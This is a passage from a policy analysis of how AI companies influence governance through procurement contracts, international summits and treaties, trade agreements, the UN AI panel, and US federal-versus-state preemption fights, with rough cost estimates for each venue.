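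But the department didn't control Anthropic, which still has its two restrictions. The department was also less free to leave than Hegseth's ultimatum implied. It wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while banning contractors from using it, and just after the ban an official told Anthropic the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing work with the company on a newer model, Mythos, and in October GSA renewed the civilian discount. These events suggest that the government both depended on Anthropic and resented it.

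The department's actions after the negotiations failed also went beyond purchasing. Any customer can decline to buy on terms it dislikes, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court, but no ordinary buyer can tell thousands of contractors to stay away from a supplier. Companies understood the precedent, and four technology trade associations that represent many of Anthropic's competitors filed briefs on its side, as did groups of retired officers and former judges. If the full court upholds the label, a supplier will have to weigh the risk of losing other customers before refusing any government demand. If it reverses, the government will be left with its power to choose, which is considerable with four capable suppliers but would be weak with only one.

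Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, takes the opposite view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), objecting to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. His objection has some merit. If Anthropic had prevailed, a private company's usage policy, which voters can't amend, would have limited how the military may watch Americans. But the clause that replaced Anthropic's terms came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum, also without public comment or a vote in Congress. A few people settled a major question about surveillance and weapons by exchanging drafts, and the public learned about it mostly because they quarreled.

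The quarrel became public because Anthropic asked for limits on what its customer could do. Suppliers usually ask for much less conspicuous terms, such as a weaker testing duty or a longer notice period before the agency can take its data elsewhere. If a supplier spends $200,000 on lawyers and sales staff to get such a term, that might raise its chance of success by 10 to 40 percentage points. Many contracts run out within five years, so the term must also survive at least one renewal, for which a 30% to 70% chance seems reasonable. Each lasting term would then cost about $700,000 to $6.7 million on average. These inputs are guesses, and a term in one office's contract is worth much less than a clarification in a federal rule, which costs roughly as much to obtain. However, a term in a government-wide agreement like OneGov can apply to every agency that orders through it.

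## International forums

Unlike purchase contracts, most agreements that governments and companies reach at international meetings on AI are not legally binding, so a company could influence them easily but gain little. How much it gains depends on the kind of forum.

| | Summits and declarations | Treaties | Trade agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The host government, with other governments and sometimes companies | Governments | Governments |
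| How companies take part | By invitation, sometimes as signatories | As observers, often outside the drafting room | As advisers to their own governments |
| Force | None in law | Binds states that ratify | Binds member states, and the others can retaliate with tariffs |

### What companies promised at the summits

Britain hosted the first global AI summit in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In November 2026 President Macron held a smaller meeting, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

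| Meeting | Governments behind the text | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Several developers would let governments test new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | 16 companies, later 20, would publish safety frameworks by the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | No comparable safety promise |
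| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Developers would share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries at first | Ten companies would disclose known risks, support some outside testing and be able to shut models down |

Companies have kept some of these promises, often late. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. About a dozen of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by around the time of the Paris summit, several of them in the final weeks. xAI published a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.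 In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google said it was honouring those promises.

The only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise like those made in Seoul is bad publicity. Who writes these promises matters mainly because governments sometimes turn them into legal duties. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks much like the ones promised in Seoul. A company that helped word the Seoul text therefore had an early say in what legislators later treated as normal practice.

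### Who sets the agenda

Critics often say that companies decide what governments discuss at these summits, and companies did have access to them. Britain invited about 40 companies and industry groups to Bletchley, along with a slightly larger number of universities and civil society organisations. More than a hundred groups and individuals signed a letter complaining that the people most affected by AI had no real voice there. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that about 50 people joined the Paris Call discussions, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft.

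The summits have also shifted their focus from the dangers of AI to investment, which suits companies that want light regulation. France used its 2025 summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. But a government that wants data centres and jobs has its own reasons to seek investment. Companies also disagreed about the change, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the 2025 summit a "missed opportunity" on safety. News reports on three of the summits, coded by Birhane and colleagues, show that companies tried to shape the debate but not that they succeeded. Planning papers that recorded who proposed each session and which sessions the host dropped would be better evidence.

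### Who softens the text

The Paris Call, published in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), offers a little evidence for the separate claim that companies weaken the wording. All the signatories promise "strict compliance" with the safety standards of national authorities, along with credible and independent outside evaluation. The passage on developers is much weaker. It commits them to supporting independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside testing today could sign that sentence and change nothing. The promise to be able to shut down models, including during training and internal use, has no such qualification.

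The Seoul companies had gone further on one point, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

Nobody has published the drafts, so the source of the softer wording is unknown. Governments hedged their own promises too, agreeing to publish only "non-sensitive" findings and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Two published versions of the declaration differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. If the Canadian text came first, somebody strengthened the declaration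 at the last moment.

Companies have bargaining power even if they propose none of the wording, because a host who wants well-known companies to sign has to offer a text they will accept. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, as did China and the United States, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The list of signatories also changed within a day. The Canadian version has six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch version adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

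Suppose a company spends $100,000 on staff time and travel, and this adds 10 to 40 percentage points to the chance of getting one softer phrase. Each phrase then costs $250,000 to $1 million, before allowing for *d*. These inputs are guesses, as in the other estimates. The price is among the lowest of any venue, but the phrase has no legal effect unless a later rule copies it, which may happen. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU is again seeking a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Its negotiators would probably start from wording that governments have already accepted.

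### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use the technology. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews and documents.

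The main dispute was over how the treaty should apply to private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover them by default but let each state opt out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies working for them, and to let each state opt in to covering other companies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position. The US was an observer with no vote, but its signature was valuable. The talks stalled at a meeting in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the US and its allies, including Israel, threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

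The final text is close to the American position. A state must address the risks from private companies, but it may either apply the treaty's duties to them or take other measures. The Commission won a requirement that each state declare its choice when it ratifies. PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the treaty didn't cover public and private actors equally.

Governments also kept everyone else out of the group that drafted the text, though 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary meetings. The group's papers were confidential, so observers couldn't ask their own members for comments. Officials said this made the work faster and stopped leaks. The United States proposed the exclusion, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which cites the news site Euractiv.

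Technology companies got most of what they wanted, but Hoxtell's account suggests that their influence did not produce this result. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but the private sector said little, and its attendance fell considerably after a draft came out in July 2023. American companies expected no new duties from the treaty, and European ones already faced the AI Act. The American negotiators had their own reasons, since Congress had passed no general AI law and the president's existing powers over private AI developers were limited.

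The companies' agreement with the outcome is therefore weak evidence that they influenced it in Strasbourg. They may have had more influence earlier, in Washington, by helping to keep Congress from passing a law, and interviews about the treaty would probably miss that. Advocacy groups with far less money did change the text. Hoxtell credits them with adding a duty to assess how AI systems affect human rights, and with some of the wording in the official commentary.

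European governments accepted a weaker treaty text partly to get the United States to sign, which it did in September 2024. The treaty does not bind the US unless it ratifies, and Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to do so.

Companies can keep attending meetings and maintaining friendly relations with a forum after its text is final. In 2026 the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement can't have affected a text adopted two years earlier, but it may matter when states decide how to monitor compliance.

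### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements attract less attention from AI policy groups than summits do, yet they contain rules that states can enforce. Software companies had long complained that some governments, especially China's, demanded their source code as a condition of entering the market. A company that hands over its code risks a local rival copying it. The United States therefore proposed that the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve countries signed in 2016, include a clause banning such demands. The clause covered only mass-market software, and the other members kept it after the US left the agreement in 2017.

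The next version was broader and had no mass-market limit. It appears in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. Under Article 19.16, a government may not require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of allowing the sale or use of software from another member country. A regulator or court may still demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, if it protects the code from disclosure. The agreement's digital rules do not cover public purchasing, as ITIF's *USMCA Set the World’s Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) notes.

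If Canada required every developer of hiring software to submit its code to an auditor before selling it, applying that rule to an American developer would probably break the clause, unless a routine audit counts as a specific inspection. Canada could still demand the code after a complaint about one product. It could also make developers report test results, which aren't source code. It is unclear whether the clause protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, because weights aren't code and aren't obviously an algorithm expressed in code.

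American companies had a formal role in the talks. US trade negotiators consult committees of advisers who may read confidential proposals, and in 2014 the Washington Post counted 480 industry representatives among the 566 advisers. Congress then voted on the USMCA under a procedure that allows no amendments, though the authority for it has since expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*. Opponents who cared enough could still force changes before the vote. In 2019 House Democrats got the negotiators to remove ten years of protection for certain expensive drugs, an issue that voters understood, but the source-code clause stayed. This fits Culpepper's theory, although the US government favoured the clause anyway, so it is unclear how much the industry's advice added.

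On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*. The agreement remains in force, with a review every year, and will expire in July 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) from ICPA, an association of import and export compliance professionals, had found no formal proposal by mid-October to change the clause for AI source code, weights or training data. The US government is taking comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

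Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* names nine trade groups and think tanks that side with industry in the review, including ITIF and the US Chamber of Commerce. It argues that companies want to strengthen the agreement's rules on source code. ITIF counts those rules among the agreement's most important commitments. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Review of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* describes the same review as an opportunity to adapt to changes in digital trade and AI, but Canada suspended its talks with the United States in August 2026 over a wider dispute.

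Suppose industry groups spend $2 million on such a clause and raise its chance of inclusion by 5 to 20 percentage points. If an included clause has an 80% to 95% chance of lasting five years, each lasting clause costs about $11 million to $50 million on average. That is more than the estimated price of a clause in a technical standard, but this kind of clause limits the laws of three countries and is very hard to repeal. The main risk for companies is that a government stops offering such clauses in new agreements. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for one at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

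### Lobbyists at the climate talks

The best-known counts of industry attendance at an international forum are for the UN climate conferences. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations, checks the participant list name by name and counts people with ties to fossil fuels, according to The Wire.

| Conference | Fossil-fuel lobbyists | What the main agreement said about fossil fuels |
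|---|---|---|
| COP27, 2022 | 636 | Cut back some coal power and inefficient subsidies |
| COP28, 2023 | 2,456 | Move away from fossil fuels in energy systems, for the first time |
| COP29, 2024 | 1,773 | No explicit repeat of that call |
| COP30, 2025 | 1,602 | No explicit mention |

COP28 had the most lobbyists and produced the strongest text, but this doesn't mean that lobbyists help. Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* notes that fossil fuels were a focal point that year, so companies had more reason to go. COP28 was also much larger than COP27, and new registration rules made delegates' employers easier to identify. At COP29, lobbyists outnumbered every national delegation except three, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. At COP30, they were one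 in 25 attendees, Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) reports.

Total attendance probably matters less than who is on the national delegations. The climate conferences decide by consensus, so a few oil-producing states can block a text, and a company that has persuaded one of these governments has little need for a large team there. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) found that 31 delegates from companies and associations with poor records on climate policy were on countries' official negotiating teams, while 222 had badges that governments give to extra guests. That count covers 103 organisations in several industries, so it is not comparable with the earlier totals.

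Public criticism seems to affect lobbyists' attendance. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, credits campaigners with the decline, although France and Belgium still brought some. The UN climate process has no formal conflict-of-interest policy on fossil fuels, according to Transparency International, so governments can still bring lobbyists back.

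### The tobacco rule

Governments took the opposite approach to tobacco. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings in the open where possible, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. A similar rule for AI would have prevented the Paris Call, which companies signed alongside governments.

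There is some evidence that the treaty's policies reduce smoking. In a 2017 study of 126 countries, Gravely and colleagues found that each additional measure a country had adopted in full, such as high taxes or smoking bans, was associated with a drop in the smoking rate of about 1.6 percentage points over ten years. But Hoffman and colleagues found in 2019 that the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption hadn't changed significantly after governments adopted the treaty. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but was higher than expected in poorer ones.

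Neither study isolates the effect of Article 5.3. The Philippines comes closer to showing how it might work. In 2010 its government restricted contact between officials and tobacco companies. In 2012 the Senate narrowly approved a large tobacco tax, and adult tobacco use fell from about 30% in 2009 to 24% in 2015. The tax probably explains much of the fall. It is harder to establish whether the restrictions helped the tax pass, because companies could still campaign in public.

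The rule would also be harder to apply to AI. A health ministry can raise cigarette taxes without information from tobacco companies, but officials who write tests for an unreleased model need information from its developer. Some parts would be easier to apply, such as publishing a record of every meeting and keeping company staff off national delegations.

### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who report every year on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. Governments and others discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026), the panel neither sets nor enforces rules.

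Negotiators changed the conflict-of-interest rule for panel candidates from draft to draft. The first draft required candidates to disclose their interests in full, judging by the International Chamber of Commerce's comments on it (ICC, 2025). The June draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, and the July draft (UN, 2025) required it again. The chamber's comments are not evidence that business caused the weaker version, since states were also arguing about their own control over the panel.

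The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States objected to the selection as opaque and that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 have their main job at large US technology companies. Those four can't outvote the other 36, but they could have more effect on a technical chapter that few others are able to check. The resolution left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

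Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel's first report for naming its funders but not the amounts they gave, and for omitting members' declarations of interests. The funders were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps its own confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues stress that the gaps are not evidence of capture.

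The report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet its own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them. A company can therefore affect the panel's conclusions without having anyone on it, through the results it publishes and those it withholds, and disclosure forms would miss this influence. The panel could reduce this dependence by stating which findings come only from developers and by asking governments' testing institutes to repeat the most important ones.

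## Moving a dispute from one venue to another

A company that loses in one venue can often try again in another. Political scientists use the term venue shopping for moving a dispute to the venue where one expects to do best. The idea is central to Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), a study of why stable US policies sometimes change suddenly. One of its cases is civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly committee of Congress largely controlled the policy, and both wanted more reactors. Opponents took the dispute to licensing hearings, courts and state governments, where officials were less committed to the industry. By the late 1970s Congress had abolished both bodies, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, though rising costs also put them off.

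E. E. Schattschneider explained in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the losing side has a reason to move a dispute. It wants to widen the conflict because new participants might change the balance, while the winning side wants to contain it. Culpepper's finding that business does best when few people are watching fits this, since business is usually already winning in a quiet venue.

### What this does to a ranking

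Suppose a company wants a lasting exemption from a testing duty, and getting one would cost $10 million at an agency, $20 million in court and $300 million in a legislature. These figures are invented. The system as a whole is then as exposed as the agency. If a reform tripled the cost of influencing the agency, the company would sue instead, so the cost of an exemption would rise only to $20 million.

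This holds only if the cheapest venue can settle the matter. If courts strike down half of the agency's exemptions, *d* halves and the agency costs as much as the court. One signature is enough to issue an executive order or to revoke it. A ruling that a state law violates the Constitution is harder to get, but no legislature can repeal it.

The number of people a decision covers also affects which venue each side prefers. A company that wants fewer rules gains by moving the dispute to the federal government, where one win can cover all fifty states. A group that wants more rules may need to win in only one large state, such as California, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for it. Much of the argument over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, follows from this difference.

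### Congress says no

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to give AI developers relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In May House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the year's main budget bill. Using that bill improved the ban's chances, because budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes, and few Republicans would reject a whole budget over one clause.

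Opponents then brought more groups into the dispute. State attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and child-safety groups objected, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the ban was too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

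Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress also has to pass, and failed again. An executive order followed in December, which Cooper, Weaver and colleagues describe in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* as a new and parallel route to the same end.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order needs the agreement of only the president, instead of majorities in both chambers of Congress. But it only directs the federal government's own work and can't void a state statute, so in this one Trump told officials to use other tools.

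| Tool | Who uses it | What had come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | Justice Department | It joined one suit, against Colorado |
| A list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | Due on 11 March 2026, still unpublished in late April |
| Withholding some federal broadband money | Commerce Department | A threat to states with "onerous" laws |
| A statement on how federal law limits state rules | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A proposal, open for comment in July 2026 |
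| A draft federal law | White House advisers | Recommendations to Congress in March 2026 |

In its proposal, the FTC argued that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had repealed its law two months before the proposal, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

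The lawsuits are the most serious of the five tools, because a court can stop a state from enforcing its law. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo of 9 January, set up a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The group is to consult four White House officials, including the special adviser for AI and crypto, about which laws to challenge. There is no docket and no comment period, so a company that dislikes a state law needs to persuade only a handful of people to get a lawsuit filed, though the government might lose it.

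### The task force in court

The Justice Department first acted on 24 April 2026, when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, the only state AI law that the executive order had singled out. The law required developers and users of AI to guard against unintended discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department (2026) argued that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it would make companies take account of race and sex, and because the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity. The suit was plainly the kind the task force exists to bring, although *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Jenner & Block) points out that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force.

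No judge ruled on the argument. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April and paused enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps decide something important about them, and explain the system's role after a refusal. Broadband Breakfast reports the privacy group's complaint that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements.

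The rewrite had begun without the task force. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since Polis signed the law in 2024. In March, before xAI sued, Polis published a proposal to drop the bias audits and rely on notices to the public. The federal government probably added some pressure to a decision that was already likely, so its *p* was small.

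By late November 2026 the task force had still not won a ruling against any state AI law. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department has since formed another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states were regulating AI more and more six months after the order.

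### Back to Congress

Supporters of preemption returned to Congress because a statute would settle what the executive order could not. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that in June the White House was negotiating a deal to override some state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety. Pairing an unpopular proposal like preemption with a popular cause makes sense if the first attempt failed partly over child safety.

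Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, instead combined preemption with new federal duties. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, has three sponsors from each party and was still in committee as of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

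Some state officials, as well as industry, want to move the dispute to Congress. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They were asking for federal rules, which is different from asking Congress to end state ones.

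Anthropic had its own version, a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had opposed the 2025 ban, which put nothing in place of the state laws, so a bill with federal duties is consistent with its earlier position. The bill is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's gift to Public First, which wants more room for state laws.

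The leaked bill would also have chosen the venue for later disputes. The government could have blocked a model only by suing and convincing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the model could have stayed in use until then. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to persuade an agency before release, and any delay would hurt the developer. A short provision on who decides and who must act first may benefit a company more than a weaker safety standard.

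### After the November election

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which changes what a federal bill is likely to contain. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would survive under a floor but not under a federal ceiling. A floor would therefore give companies little of the uniformity they have been asking for, and someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective.

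President Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to push legislators towards lighter rules that the president would sign. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Because each side can block the other, the most likely result for some time is no federal statute. State laws would stay in force, and companies that dislike them would have to keep challenging them in court, state by state.

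### What lobbying totals can and can't tell

Federal law requires companies that lobby Congress or the executive branch to report their spending every quarter. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's reported total rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to about $3 million. Meta, which also lobbies on privacy and children's safety, reported about $26 million in 2025. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until 20 January 2027, so a full-year comparison with 2025 is not yet possible.

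These totals can't be broken down by venue. A report lists the subjects a company lobbied on and the chambers and agencies it contacted, but gives a single sum. If a lobbyist discusses the FRONTIER Act with a House committee and chip licences with the Commerce Department, both meetings go into the same figure. The totals also leave out written comments on a docket, lawsuits, engineers' time on standards committees and donations to super PACs. Companies may choose between accounting methods, one of which counts lobbying in the states, so two companies with equal totals may have done different amounts of federal lobbying.

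A low total is therefore poor evidence that a company has little influence. Dividing the total among venues would require an assumption like the one Kang needed to divide lobbying money among energy policies.

### Does blocking one venue only shift the money?

Opponents of limits on lobbying or campaign spending often say that money will find other ways to influence policy, and research on how groups choose venues partly supports them. Hye Young You's *Ex Post Lobbying* (2017) shows that interest groups do much of their lobbying on a bill after it becomes law, when agencies decide how to carry it out. Groups also turn to the courts. Susan Olson's *Interest-Group Litigation in Federal District Court* (1990) found that an older theory, that groups sue when they have few allies in the elected branches, explains only some lawsuits. The civil rights organisation NAACP fits that theory, since it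 sued when Southern senators blocked its bills, but well-connected groups sue too.

Groups don't always choose venues carefully. Sarah Pralle (2003) studied Canadian environmentalists who took a dispute over logging from the provincial government to foreign customers and the international press. She concluded that experiment, habit and a group's self-image can shape venue shopping as much as calculation does. A group with twenty staff lawyers, for example, is likely to think of suing first. Money may therefore move between venues more slowly than the simple theory predicts.

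The preemption fight is a rough test of whether industry money moves from one venue to another. In August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favours a single national standard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying totals also rose that year, so the industry's money didn't leave Washington. The industry was growing fast, and its spending might have risen whatever the Senate had done.

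The ban that failed in Congress would have covered every state for ten years. After a year, the executive order that replaced it had led to one intervention in a lawsuit and no ruling. The dispute moved to a worse venue for the people who moved it, as one should expect if they had tried the most promising venue first. Blocking a venue usually makes influence more expensive, even when it doesn't stop the spending.

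The exception is a move to a quieter venue. A company that loses a public fight over a statute may still be able to contest the statute's definitions in a standards committee, where *c* is lower and fewer opponents can afford to attend. Disputes can also move from standards committees to legislatures, as when European companies cited unfinished standards and got legislators to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties.

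### When public groups changed venue and won

Public groups have benefited from venue shopping when an existing law supported their case. In 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment, a small non-profit, and 18 other organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003. The groups sued, with a dozen states and several cities, and lost in the appeals court. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases and that the agency had given no lawful reason for refusing to act.

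The groups could hardly have won this from Congress, where the Waxman–Markey climate bill failed after a far more expensive campaign. They also needed a state's help, which money doesn't buy. The Court allowed the case because Massachusetts was losing coastline to rising seas, an injury that a non-profit might not have been able to show. The ruling only made the EPA reconsider. In December 2009, under a new president, the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it revoked that finding in February 2026 under another. The groups' win lasted 16 years, far beyond the five-year test for *d*.

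For AI, state attorneys general may be able to do what Massachusetts did. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on 14 October 2026 eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The suits rest on ordinary laws against deceptive trade practices, so no legislature had to pass an AI bill first. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep generally applicable laws in force, probably including these, so this venue might stay open even if a federal statute overrode state AI rules.
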